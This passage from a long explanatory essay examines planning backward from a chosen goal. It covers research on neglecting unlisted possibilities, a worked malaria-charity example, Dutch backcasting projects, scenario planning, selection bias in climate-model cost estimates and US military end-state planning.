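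| Who, and which branches they couldn't see | "Other" should get | "Other" got | Share of the missing probability moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 47% | 14% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 61% | 23% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 44% | 22% | 41% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people, which seems a little unfair because they moved about two and a half times as much of the missing probability as the students who saw the same tree. They still missed more than half of it, though they could presumably have named the missing causes easily. The size of their advantage is uncertain because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the shortened one.

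Doctors make the same kind of error. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described to 59 hospital doctors a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half used a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The first group gave "none of the above" 50 percent, but the second group gave the same possibilities, three of them now named, a total of 69 percent. The first group put the probability of gastroenteritis at 31 percent, and the second put it at 16 percent.

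That is a milder error than the students made with the car, but it can change what people do. In another case, Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a patient with fever, headache and a long-standing immune disease, and said that many diagnoses were possible. When they named only sinusitis as an example, 20 percent of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32 percent when they named four more serious conditions as well.

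Asking people about an outcome isn't enough to make them overrate it. The researchers asked one group of students how likely a heart-attack patient was to survive his hospital stay and another how likely he was to die during it. The answers averaged 78 and 21 percent, which add up to almost exactly 100. But when they divided the patient's future into four periods and asked four groups of doctors about one period each, the answers added up to 164 percent. Naming one of two possibilities brings the other to mind, but when there are four, people give less thought to the three that aren't named. A success story names one path and leaves out an unknown number of others, so it is much more like the case with four.

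### Why unnamed possibilities lose their share

The simplest explanation is that people judge by what comes to mind, and "all other problems" brings little to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested this against two other explanations, that people are unsure which causes belong under which heading and that they trust the experimenter's list to contain everything important. Russo and Kolzow concluded that failing to think of the missing causes was a broad threat to such estimates, and that unclear headings could add to it.

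Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed a different mechanism. They think people begin by giving every item on a list an equal share of the probability, such as about 14 percent each for seven items or 25 percent each for four, and then adjust too little for what they know. Their final estimates therefore depend on how somebody happened to divide the list, which psychologists call *partition dependence*. In five studies, the effect was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

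Equal shares cannot fully explain the car study. Someone who starts at 25 percent and moves part of the way toward 47 should end up between the two, but the students ended up at 14. Students gave "other" less than a quarter on both of their shortened trees, and mechanics did the same on theirs. People must also have failed to think of the missing causes, or doubted that the experimenter had left out anything large.

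Partition dependence itself has held up fairly well. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four studies from 2003 with 603 Americans. Some participants estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, and others the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday. These are the same event, but the first wording suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025), a review of the replication, reports that eight of the replication's eleven effects went in the original direction, but seven of those were smaller than in 2003.

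Ding and Feldman found no consistent effect in the one study where people chose a bet instead of stating a probability, so the effect may not extend to decisions, which are what a planner cares about. The medical students' scans suggest that it does, but they come from a single scenario.

### Paths that nobody has listed

Suppose the charity's staff had written down only the vaccine story and a line for "some other way", which should get 0.30. They would give that line between 0.05 and 0.08 if they treated it as the students treated "all other problems", and 0.12 if they did as well as the mechanics. The break-even point is 0.07, so staff who resemble the students might choose either project, and staff who resemble the mechanics would correctly choose B. But if they also think the vaccine story has an even chance, the break-even point rises to 0.17 and all of them choose A. The comparison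 is rough because the students and mechanics were dividing up failures that they knew had happened, while the charity is estimating the chance of a success that may never come.

Writing out the six other paths fixes part of the problem, but there may be more that nobody on the staff has thought of. In the experiments, the researchers had removed the branches themselves, so they could work out what "other" should have received. A planner can't do that, and can learn from the experiments only that the figure for "some other way" will probably be too low, but not by how much.

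People also have trouble with "or" statements, such as success by any of seven paths. They sometimes judge "A or B" to be less likely than A alone. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (2026) ranks this *disjunction fallacy*, along with the conjunction fallacy, among the most reliable findings about human judgment.

Telling one story first may make others harder to think of. In *Part-set cuing in option generation* (2009), people who saw some options as examples came up with significantly fewer options than people who saw none. Older adults showed the effect too. A facilitator who opens a workshop with the vaccine story and then asks for alternatives may therefore get a shorter list than one who asks first.

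Asking for a very long list can also backfire. Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, had people name reasons why something might fail. Those asked for more reasons gave a lower share to "all other problems" than those asked for fewer. They found the longer task difficult and seem to have taken that as a sign that other problems were rare. In further experiments, this happened mainly to people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more judged by the reasons they had recalled. A board of trustees told to think of a dozen other ways to end malaria could struggle to come up with eight and conclude that the vaccine is the only serious hope.

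A shortened list can change people's estimate of the total probability as well as each item's share of it. In a second fault-tree study, people who saw a shortened tree judged the car less likely to fail at all. If success works the same way, a board that has seen only the vaccine path may give up on the goal when the vaccine fails. On the figures above, the other six paths would still give a 38 percent chance of ending malaria in the district.

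An action can help on a path nobody has listed if its usefulness doesn't depend on a particular story. Knowing where malaria remains would probably help with most methods of ending it, including ones not yet invented, whereas cold storage for a vaccine probably would not. But this argument is easy to abuse, because almost any general activity, such as hiring people or holding conferences, can look useful on paths nobody can describe, and nobody can measure how much it would help. B comes out ahead on the listed paths alone, so the case for B doesn't depend on this argument.

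### When to concentrate

B is valuable because one project serves many paths at once. That isn't a reason for the charity to divide its money among the paths. If it gave a seventh of its budget to each of the seven specialist projects, and each achieved a seventh of its full effect, together they would add 0.014 to the chance of success, about a third of what A would add by itself.

Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that people still tend to spread money over whatever categories they are shown, so regrouping the same options changes who gets what. A planner who has just learned to list seven paths could easily go from the mistake of planning for only one to the mistake of funding all seven just because they are listed.

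If every extra dollar did as much good as the last, splitting a budget would never beat putting it all into the best project. Splitting helps when returns diminish, so that the second million spent on a project achieves less than the first. But several common features of real projects favour concentrating the budget.

Fixed costs give a small organisation a strong reason to concentrate on one programme, but they are only a weak reason for a large one. Suppose any programme in the district costs 4 million dollars to set up before it helps anyone, and the charity has 10 million. One programme leaves 6 million for the work itself, while two leave 2 million between them. With a budget of 100 million, one programme leaves 96 million and two leave 92 million, and the benefits of the second could easily outweigh the difference.

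**Increasing returns.** Protecting half the district may reduce cases without stopping transmission, but protecting nearly everyone could end it. Suppose half the budget buys only a quarter of a project's effect. If the staff can't agree and split the money evenly between A and B, which seems the fairest compromise, they add 0.029 to the chance of success, less than either project would add with the full budget. Concentrating the money has this advantage until a project is large enough to work. After that, further money may do more elsewhere.

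Either project can have the whole budget, so these arguments favour A over B only if B tries to do too much at once. Its health workers might, for instance, have to treat fevers, hand out medicine and trace cases, and be unable to do any of these on the necessary scale. B would do worse than A if it raised each path by less than about 8 percent instead of 15.

**Coordination.** A shared success story can be worth adopting even if it isn't the best one, because some plans work only if several organisations choose the same one. Suppose there are two plans, and each can work only if a ministry, a donor and a charity all back it. With full backing, one has a 30 percent chance of success and the other 20 percent. If each organisation chose by tossing a coin, all three would choose the better plan one time in eight and the worse plan one time in eight, so the overall chance of success would be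 about 6 percent. Agreeing on the worse plan would raise it to 20 percent.

This depends on whether the others will follow and whether the plan needs the charity. If the vaccine programme lacks only cold storage, the charity's money could be worth far more there than a fifth of the path's probability. If a dozen larger donors have already paid for cold storage, another contribution adds little, and the charity should look at the paths they have neglected. A field where everyone has adopted the same story is well coordinated but may have nobody working on other paths.

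**Steps that work only together.** Cold storage without vaccinators delivers no doses. If A's three parts are all necessary and cost the same, two-thirds of A is worth nothing, and a charity that can't afford the last part shouldn't buy the first two. But suppose the charity has already bought the cold storage and trained the vaccinators. Buying the records would then cost a third of A's price and bring the whole 0.041. If B's effect is proportional to its funding, spending the same money on B would bring about 0.025. The charity should now finish A, even though it would have done better to start with B.

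That reasoning holds only while the remaining steps are as likely to work as they were at the start. If the vaccine fails its trials, finishing the records adds nothing, however much the charity has already spent.

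## What has happened when scenario planners and climate modellers worked backward?

Planners and modellers have worked backward from chosen futures since the 1970s, on problems as large as a country's food supply or the world's energy system. Some of these projects started work that was still going years later, but nobody has shown that the method makes a desired future more likely. The evidence from climate modelling is clearer because the models produce comparable figures. Many models could not produce a scenario that met the strictest climate targets, and the cost estimates came only from those that could, so the targets looked cheaper than they were.

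### Several futures or one

Planners often combine *scenario planning* and backcasting, but use them to answer different questions. In scenario planning, an organisation describes several very different futures, without assuming that any of them will happen, and checks how its plans would do in each. A port might imagine a trade war, a boom and a long run of cheap oil, then look for a way to expand that it wouldn't regret in any of them. In backcasting, planners start from the one future they want.

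John Robinson, who named backcasting, had a good reason to prefer it for some problems. As Wilson and colleagues report his argument, people's choices can bring about a desirable future even if another looks more likely from past and present conditions. A forecaster who extends current trends treats them as fixed, even though a planner may be trying to change them. If car traffic has grown for forty years, the forecast will show more traffic, and a government that builds roads to match will help the forecast come true.

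Quist (2007), in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, summarises the conditions that suit the method: the problem is complex and persistent, solving it takes major change, current trends are part of the problem, markets don't deal with its side effects, and there is enough time for alternatives to develop. In one version of backcasting that Kishita and colleagues describe, planners set the goal and then ask whether anyone could reach it without structural change. If so, they use ordinary planning instead.

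These are reasons to start from the goal, but they do not help anyone judge whether the goal is within reach. Wilson and colleagues compare backcasting with decision analysis, a family of formal methods for choosing between options. Decision analysts try to measure uncertainties and allow for them. People use backcasting because the distant future is uncertain, but the method does nothing further to address that uncertainty.

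### What backcasting projects left behind

Dutch organisations ran several dozen backcasting projects from the early 1990s, and Quist looked at what had become of three of them after five to ten years. All three concerned food or farmland, and each had brought together people from research, business, government and public interest groups.

The first, Novel Protein Foods, was part of a government technology programme and ran in the mid-1990s. According to TU Delft (2007), its vision was a Netherlands where new protein foods had replaced 40 percent of meat by 2040. Thirty researchers and nine institutes took part, and the government and companies funded it. The second, in the same programme, was about combining farming with nature, recreation and water management on the same land. The third, from 1998 to 2000, was about how households could eat more sustainably.

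The first two projects led researchers to set up new programmes and public bodies to change some policies. In the protein project, companies also invested in developing and selling products. The government provided most of the money. The household project led to very little. Even the successful projects had produced only what Quist calls niches, small areas of activity that might grow into a larger change. He calls them stepping stones and says they don't guarantee that the change will happen over the next 30 to 40 years. Quist, Thissen and Vergragt (2011) later published an article on the impact of such projects, subtitled "from vision to niche".

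Quist measured follow-up rather than progress toward the goal. He rated the protein project well because people were researching and selling meat substitutes, and it would have rated equally well if the Dutch were eating as much meat as before.

He found that a single vision helped follow-up and several visions hindered it, which is his most awkward finding for anyone worried about planning from one story. It also helped if senior people in the participating organisations protected the work and if somebody emerged to champion the vision. The benefit of a single vision fits the case of the ministry, the donor and the charity, which could succeed only by backing the same plan. But a group that commits to one story will naturally do more in line with it, whether or not it was the best choice.

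The comparison is also very weak. Quist lists eight features that helped follow-up, but three projects are far too few to separate their effects. The warning about multiple visions seems to rest largely on the only project with little follow-up, which also differed from the others in subject, date and the programme that ran it. Quist chose only projects that had finished, involved a broad range of people and produced at least one vision. Any that fell apart halfway are missing, and the same kind of omission makes surviving companies a poor guide to strategy.

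None of the three had a comparison group either. Nobody knows how much research on meat substitutes the Netherlands would have had without the project, or with a project that used forecasts. The visions also changed, because people who joined later adjusted them to suit their own preferences. That probably helped the visions last, but it also makes it easier for someone looking back to find activities that match them.

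Even if the projects caused all the follow-up, reasoning backward may have had little to do with it. Quist writes that looking back from the desired future, the step backcasting is named after, is "the least developed and elaborated part" of the approach. Perhaps the follow-up happened because the organisers put people with money and influence in the same room and gave them a goal they liked. Wilson and colleagues similarly noticed that much had been written about the theory of backcasting and how to construct visions, but much less about how to get from a vision to something a government could do this year.

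Later research has not filled these gaps. Kishita and colleagues counted 753 papers on backcasting published between 1973 and 2022, but found only a few attempts to compare projects systematically. After fifty years of use, there is evidence that the method can get people working together, but not that they end up closer to the goal than they would have without it.

### When experts imagine many futures

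If working from one story makes people neglect the other paths, imagining more futures is the natural cure, but it can create a new problem. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts, found this when he tested roughly that approach in experiments he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

Tetlock asked experts to estimate the probabilities of various political futures, such as Quebec leaving Canada, and had them work through scenarios in which each came about. The scenarios divided broad outcomes into more specific ones, such as secession after a particular kind of crisis. The experts found reasons why each could happen and raised their estimates of its probability, as support theory would predict. But they didn't lower their other estimates to match, so the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to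 more than one.

Suppose an expert starts by giving Canada an 80 percent chance of staying together and a 20 percent chance of breaking up. She then imagines three ways it might break up and gives them 20, 15 and 15 percent. Each figure looks modest, so she will notice the problem only if she adds them up. The three break-up scenarios come to 50 percent, and the 80 percent she still gives to Canada staying together brings her total to 130 percent.

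The exercise most affected the experts Tetlock called foxes. He took the term from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who divided thinkers into hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. Tetlock's foxes were usually the better forecasters because they drew on many ideas and doubted grand theories. But they also took new possibilities seriously, so they were more easily persuaded by a scenario than hedgehogs, who tended to reject any story that didn't fit their view. The foxes' forecasts became less accurate because the scenarios mostly described dramatic changes, and most of those changes didn't happen.

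Other researchers have found benefits. Paul Schoemaker reported in *Multiple scenario development* (1993) that people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. This is usually an improvement, because people's ranges tend to be much too narrow. He saw that scenarios work partly by exploiting the conjunction fallacy. A detailed story makes an unusual future feel possible, which counteracts people's overconfidence about the future they already expect. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported an experiment with management students in which scenario planning improved their decisions and made the students less sensitive to how a problem was worded.

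These findings are compatible with Tetlock's because the researchers measured different things. Someone who has imagined several futures for the oil market might sensibly widen her range for next year's price from $60–90 to $40–120. She might also give each of four incompatible stories a 40 percent chance, even though those chances add up to 160 percent. Scenarios seem to help people notice what could happen, but to mislead them when they use the stories to estimate probabilities.

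*Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) suggests the benefits are fairly modest. Experts who evaluated investments under multiple scenarios did not become more or less confident overall. They did change their minds about particular investments, depending on how those performed in the scenarios, and they moved toward more flexible options. For the malaria charity, such a shift would favour health workers over cold storage. But none of these experiments tested backcasting, and none followed a real organisation long enough to see whether it did better.

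### How a climate model finds a route

Climate researchers reason backward on a much larger scale. They work out how the world could keep warming below some limit by using *integrated assessment models*, which are simplified computer models of the economy, the energy system, farming and land, and often parts of the climate. The modeller supplies assumptions about population, economic growth, resources and technology, then sets the limit, often as a maximum concentration of greenhouse gases in 2100 or as a *carbon budget*, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit. The program then searches for a way to stay within the limit, usually the cheapest.

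For a model that plans the whole century at once, the problem looks roughly like this. Let E be the emissions that would occur in year t without any climate policy, a the amount avoided in that year, C the cost of avoiding it, r the discount rate and B the carbon budget. The program chooses a for every year so as to minimise

Σ C(a) / (1 + r)^t

subject to

Σ (E − a) ≤ B

where both sums run over all the years. The first line is the total cost, with later costs counting for less. The second is the condition that emissions stay within the budget. Other models work through the century one period at a time and do not look ahead, but they too have to meet the limit.

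The limit works like the assumption of success in a workshop. Every route has to end at the target, however expensive that is, so the program can't return a cheaper route that leads to a warmer world. But unlike workshop participants, it can fail. If no route satisfies the conditions, it stops without a solution, much as Aristotle's doctor gives up when he reaches an impossible step.

*Assessing Transformation Pathways* (2014), from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, describes what such routes leave out. The models usually assume that markets work well, and they cannot directly represent many social and political forces, including shocks like the oil crisis of the 1970s. Because the models search for low costs, their scenarios tend to describe what the world ought to do on economic grounds. A government can use such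 a route to learn what a target would require, but not to predict whether anyone will follow it.

### The models that dropped out

Failure becomes a problem when somebody averages the results. Suppose a family asks ten builders to price a house finished within a year, and the quotes average $300,000. The family then asks for the same house in six months. Eight builders refuse, and the two most efficient, who had each quoted $200,000, now ask for $280,000. The average quote has fallen by $20,000, even though both remaining builders raised their prices.

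Tavoni and Tol (2010), in *Counting only the hits?*, showed that reviews of climate costs had made this mistake. They examined the IPCC's 2007 report, which drew on 118 results for limiting warming to between 3.2 and 4.0 °C but only six for 2.0 to 2.4 °C. In the reported figures, tightening the target from 3.6 to 3.0 °C doubled the cost, while tightening it from 3.0 to 2.2 °C added only 37.5 percent. But in the models themselves, each further cut costs more than the one before, so the most likely explanation was that only models with low cost estimates had reported results for the strictest target.

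To measure the effect, Tavoni and Tol needed to know which modelling attempts had failed, which published studies seldom report. They found this information in a comparison organised by the Energy Modeling Forum, a group based at Stanford University. Ten modelling teams had agreed to attempt ten scenarios and report any they couldn't solve. Some teams used more than one version of their model, so there were 11 runs for each scenario and 110 possible results. Only 68 runs produced results. The others failed because the world had already passed the limit before any cuts began, the program could not find a solution, or the route needed a carbon price of more than $1,000 a tonne in 2012.

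The scenarios differed in three ways. The limit for 2100 was 450, 550 or 650 parts per million (ppm) of greenhouse gases, measured as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, and only 450 was compatible with keeping warming to 2 °C. Some scenarios allowed *overshoot*, which means exceeding the limit temporarily and returning to it by 2100. Developing countries joined the effort at once in some scenarios and later in others. The table gives the average cost in six of the scenarios as a percentage of world economic output, with future amounts discounted at 5 percent a year.

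| Limit, overshoot and participation | Runs that found a route, out of 11 | Average cost reported | Average with the gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 ppm, no overshoot, all join at once | 11 | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| 550 ppm, no overshoot, all join at once | 11 | 1.30% | 1.30% |
| 550 ppm, no overshoot, some join later | 6 | 2.24% | 2.21% |
| 450 ppm, overshoot, all join at once | 7 | 2.70% | 4.42% |
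| 450 ppm, no overshoot, all join at once | 2 | 2.58% | 8.03% |
| 450 ppm, overshoot, some join later | 2 | 3.62% | 8.43% |

In the reported averages, staying below 450 ppm throughout costs less (2.58 percent) than being allowed to exceed it temporarily (2.70 percent). No single cost-minimising model could produce that result, because allowing an overshoot only adds options.

Seven runs found a route to 450 ppm with overshoot. The four that included a technology for taking carbon dioxide out of the air had an average cost of 1.31 percent, and the three without it averaged 4.54 percent. When the modellers ruled out overshoot, all three runs without the technology failed, as did two of the four with it. The remaining two averaged 2.58 percent, nearly twice the earlier average for runs with the technology, but the overall average still fell because the most expensive runs were no longer included.

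The absence of the failed runs from the average also made the cost estimate look more certain. The two remaining runs gave almost the same cost, so the standard error of their average, a measure of how far it might be off, was only 0.01 percentage points. A reader could mistake this for agreement among experts about a difficult target, when nine of the 11 runs had found no way to reach it.

### A disputed correction

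Tavoni and Tol estimated the missing costs from the ones they had. They fitted a formula to the logarithm of the reported costs:

ln(cost) = m − 1.65F + 0.42D − 0.91O

Here m is a figure for each model, which depends partly on whether the model includes carbon removal. F is the limit expressed as *radiative forcing*, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre. D is 1 if developing countries join late, O is 1 if the scenario allows overshoot, and each is otherwise 0. Since the formula predicts the logarithm of the cost, each change multiplies the cost. Late participation multiplies it by about 1.5 and allowing overshoot by about 0.4. Going from 550 to 450 ppm lowers F from 3.7 to 2.6 and multiplies the cost by about 6.

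For models without carbon removal, the average cost for 550 ppm is 1.74 percent. A run with that cost would therefore get a cost of nearly 11 percent for 450 ppm. Filling the gaps this way raises the average for 450 ppm without overshoot from 2.58 to 8.03 percent, and its standard error from 0.01 to 1.54.

The evidence for the error is much stronger than the evidence for the corrected figure of 8.03 percent. Nine of the 11 values behind that figure come from the formula and average about 9 percent. The formula assumes that tightening the limit multiplies every model's cost by the same factor. Tavoni and Tol tried more sophisticated methods but had too little data for them, and they presented the method they used as one way of making the correction.

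Barker and Crawford-Brown (2013), in *Are estimated costs of stringent mitigation biased?*, rejected the whole exercise. They objected that Tavoni and Tol had used one set of model runs when the literature contained many more estimates, and had mixed two different measures of cost. They also thought there were too few results to fill in the rest statistically. A correction could equally go the other way, by estimating what the expensive models would have reported if they had included carbon removal. Stricter targets may require policies and technologies that looser ones don't, so strict scenarios can reasonably contain more of them. In their view, the literature shows that costs are highly uncertain and could even be negative, and models that cannot solve for strict targets are "not fit for purpose".

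Tavoni and Tol (2013) answered in a three-page rejoinder, but the most important point can be settled without deciding which models are right. If Barker and Crawford-Brown are correct that the models without carbon removal are no good, an analyst should leave them out for every target, not only the targets they failed to reach. Among the runs with carbon removal, the average cost of staying below the limit throughout is 0.53 percent for 550 ppm and 2.58 percent for 450 ppm, so the stricter target costs about five times as much. The raw averages make it look only twice as expensive because they include the models without carbon removal at 550 and exclude them at 450. Even the fivefold figure is uncertain, because two of the four runs with carbon removal also failed at 450.

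The critics have a stronger case when they say that a model's failure doesn't show that a target is impossible. The IPCC agrees, except where a route would break a physical law, for example when people have already used up the carbon budget and have no way of removing carbon. More often, modellers have pushed a model beyond what they built it for. It may be unable to represent such fast changes in the energy system or such high carbon prices, and a later version may find a route where an earlier one didn't. That is a reason to distrust the 8.03 percent as an estimate of what the target would cost, but it doesn't justify leaving the failures out of the average.

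The IPCC accepted this point in its 2014 report, citing Tavoni and Tol. It noted that researchers generally publish only the scenarios they managed to produce, except in comparisons designed to record failures. A reader therefore can't tell whether a kind of scenario is rare because few people tried it or because many tried and failed. The IPCC also warned against treating its collection of scenarios as a random sample, because some teams contributed many more than others.

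People who summarise the results tend to leave out such warnings. RealClimate (2014), a website run by climate scientists, explained that ambitious climate protection would lower economic growth by only 0.06 percentage points a year, from 2 percent to 1.94. After 85 years, the world would be about 5 percent poorer than otherwise, before counting any damage avoided, and RealClimate noted that under some circumstances the loss in 2100 could reach 11 percent. These costs come from model runs that reached the climate target, so they assume that a route to it exists and that governments take a cheap one.

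### Borrowing from later in the century

Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage was the technology that separated the cheap runs from the expensive ones. Farmers grow plants, which take carbon dioxide out of the air. Power stations burn the plants, capture the carbon dioxide and store it underground, so in principle each round leaves less in the atmosphere.

Allowing carbon removal in the carbon budget problem creates solutions for targets that had none. Without removal, the world can at best cut its emissions to zero, so a budget that people have already overspent stays overspent. If the remaining budget is 400 billion tonnes, removal lets the world emit 700 billion and take 300 billion back later.

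Discounting then favours delaying removal until late in the century. Suppose avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide today costs $100, while removing a tonne in 50 years will cost $300. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the later cost counts as 300 / 1.05^50, or about $26. A program that minimises the total cost will select removal, although it costs three times as much, until it reaches some other limit, such as the supply of land. Tavoni and Tol point out that a lower discount rate would narrow the cost gap between models with and without the technology.

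For years the standard target in these studies was 550 ppm. Then governments began to discuss 450 ppm, a level that people had thought unlikely only five years earlier, and wanted to know what it would cost. Many existing models could not reach it. According to Tavoni and Tol, this pushed modellers toward more optimistic assumptions about the technologies available. The models that reached the strictest target therefore included some that could already reach it and others that people had changed so that they could.

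In an earlier version of their article, Tavoni and Tol (2009) expected the range of cost estimates to shrink as more teams added carbon removal to their models in order to run strict scenarios. Readers could easily mistake the narrower range for growing knowledge. If ten models agree because they all include the same untested technology, their agreement adds very little to the result of any one of them.

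Two of the models in the 2009 comparison had the world removing 15 to 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year more than it emitted, or about 40 to 50 percent of today's fossil fuel emissions. Tavoni and Tol questioned whether so much could be stored safely, and noted that growing the plants could affect land use and food supplies. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Smith, Geden and colleagues, 2024) puts actual removal at about 2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by forests and other conventional uses of land. Newer methods, including bioenergy with carbon capture, account for only about 1.3 million tonnes of that.

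Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters made the best-known case against relying on future carbon removal in *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016). Governments had begun to treat removal as a kind of insurance, but their plans depended on it and would fail if the technology did. Anderson and Peters considered this a gamble with other people's welfare, because the people who postpone emissions cuts won't live with the result. The promise of removal also makes it easier to put off cuts that are already possible.

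The carbon taxes needed to cut emissions by 95 percent or more by 2050 would also raise about 7 percent of world economic output, according to Tol (2023), or half of all the tax that governments now collect. Subsidies for removing carbon dioxide from the air would cost 6.6 percent of output, with a range from 0.3 to 7.1. Tol calls these figures conservative, because the models behind them assume ideal policies and ignore the cost of raising the revenue. These amounts are easy to balance in a model, but finance ministers would have to persuade voters to accept both the tax and the subsidies.

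Modellers can reasonably reply that governments asked how the world could meet a very strict target after decades of delay, and that the carbon budget leaves few ways to do so without removing carbon. The models show what would have to be true, and a reader who finds 20 billion tonnes a year incredible has learned something useful about the target. *A low energy demand scenario for meeting the 1.5 °C target* (Grubler, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) describes another route, which avoids bioenergy with carbon capture by sharply cutting the world's energy use, though that is a large assumption too.

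Both sides can be right, since they are talking about different uses of the same scenarios. A route with huge amounts of carbon removal is an honest answer to "what would it take?" It becomes a problem when a government treats it as evidence that the target can still be met and plans this decade's emissions on that basis. Like the vaccine in the charity's story, the removal in the 2070s is then a step that nobody has achieved but that the rest of the plan depends on.

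### Checking the routes against experience

Since 2024, researchers have worked harder to assess how likely the world is to follow these routes. One method compares a step in a route with how similar steps went in the past. In *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage and the requirements of climate targets*, Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024) looked at how often planned carbon capture projects had failed and how fast other technologies that depended on government policy had grown. To stay on course for 2 °C, carbon capture would have to grow at least as fast in the 2030s as wind power did in the 2000s, and faster after 2040 than nuclear power did in the 1970s and 1980s. Only about 10 percent of the published routes stayed within the limits that this history suggests.

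The charity had no base rates of this kind for its vaccine. Base rates can mislead when the future differs from the past, and solar power has grown much faster than many modellers expected. But someone who thinks carbon capture will do the same now has to explain why.

Other researchers build the obstacles into the models. In *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints*, Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues (2024) ran several models with emissions updated to 2023. In the most ambitious scenarios, the world had about a 50 percent chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6 °C. When they added limits on how fast technologies can spread and on how much governments of differing competence can achieve, the best available chance fell to between 5 and 45 percent, depending on the constraints. The limits on governments reduced it most. These figures assume that every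 government does as much as the constraints allow, so they aren't forecasts.

In 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme expected average warming to pass 1.5 °C, very likely within a decade. Any route that still ends at 1.5 °C therefore has to go above it and come back, so overshoot is also no longer just an option for making the target cheaper. Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, warned that coming back may be harder than the central estimates suggest. If the climate proves more sensitive than expected, the world might need to remove several hundred billion extra tonnes of carbon dioxide. Some effects, such as rising seas, would continue for centuries even after temperatures fell.

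Overshoot may not save money either. Analysis published by the UK government calls scenarios where overshooting is cheaper "highly unlikely". They require very low damage from climate change, no side benefits from cutting emissions and a high discount rate. Many of the older cost comparisons included only the cost of cutting emissions, which made overshoot seem cheaper.

Even a realistic route to a target is the wrong guide for some decisions. In *The unconditional probability distribution of future emissions and temperatures*, Venmans and Carr (2022) ask how high to build a dyke that will be in use for more than 50 years. The builder needs to know how probable different temperatures are, counting both the worlds in which governments meet their targets and those in which they miss them. A dyke designed for a world that stays below 2 °C will be high enough if the plan works, but if the plan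 fails, the sea will rise further and the dyke may be too low.

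## What does military planning from a desired end state show?

American officers routinely plan backward from a desired end state, so their wars are some of the largest tests of the method. It suits operations with an end that everyone can recognise and that armed force can achieve, such as driving an invader out of a country. The planning for Iraq in 2003 went badly wrong, and scholars disagree about why. Planners may have failed because they didn't start from the peace they wanted, or thinking about a distant peace may have made them careless. A few wars can't settle the question, but Iraq shows that planners can work carefully toward an end point that is set too early.

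### From the end state to the tasks

*Joint Publication 5-0* is the main planning manual for operations involving more than one of the US armed services. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* calls it the "keystone document for joint planning". Monk's *End State* (2017), a paper for the Air War College, explains the planning procedure in the 2011 edition.

The commander and staff first agree on the end state. They then ask which conditions it requires, which objectives would create those conditions, and which events would make each next step possible. The result is a rough script for the operation. In a separate seven-step process, the staff examine the mission, compare ways of carrying it out, choose one and write the orders. They also divide the operation into phases so that transport planners know which units to send and when.

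Here is a simplified version for a small country that a neighbour has invaded:

1. End state: the invading army has left and the government is back in its capital.
2. Condition: the invaders can no longer hold their positions or bring up supplies.
3. Objectives: cut the supply roads and keep enemy aircraft on the ground.
4. Tasks: bomb the bridges and destroy the radars near the border.

Monk calls the procedure a superb tool for this kind of work, citing the Normandy landings and the expulsion of the Iraqi army from Kuwait. Both goals were precise and could be achieved mostly by force, conditions that suit a backward search.

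He objects to using the same procedure to plan strategy for a whole region. A command responsible for the Pacific will still be responsible for it next year, whatever happens this year, so planners who must have an end state have to make one up. Armed Forces Journal's *War Planning for Wicked Problems* makes a similar complaint about American war plans, which often go into detail for well over the first hundred days even though wicked problems have no point at which the work is finished.

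Official guidance has moved some way toward the critics. The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual, *Joint Planning*, added a chapter on organising daily operations outside combat and required commands to offer several workable options. Plans for particular crises became branches of a campaign already under way. Since January 2019 the Joint Chiefs have described doctrine as official advice that ranks below the commander's judgment. A doctrine note from that year, *Competition Continuum*, called end states "unhelpful" in lasting rivalries.

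Planning from a desired end state has persisted despite the criticism. Baker (2023), in *Choosing Your Problems*, welcomed the note and the removal of the fixed sequence of phases, but pointed out that the note still calls for commanders to offer options that lead to "sustainable and acceptable outcomes". Baker also examined an army manual on planning for complex problems, which uses the phrase "end state" at least 90 times.

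### Planning for Iraq

In 1998, after American airstrikes on Iraq, General Anthony Zinni noticed that he had a plan to defeat Saddam Hussein's army but none to rebuild the country. Zinni headed Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East. *Mastering the Endgame of War* (Tierney, 2014) describes what happened next.

In 1999 Zinni held Desert Crossing, a war game about Iraq after Hussein. The players expected rival groups to bid for power, the country to break up along religious or ethnic lines, and Iran to become more hostile to the United States. Zinni asked the State Department, the Commerce Department and others to help prepare for this, but they weren't interested. A few years later, when he had retired and war was close, he called his old headquarters to recommend the game, but the people there had never heard of it.

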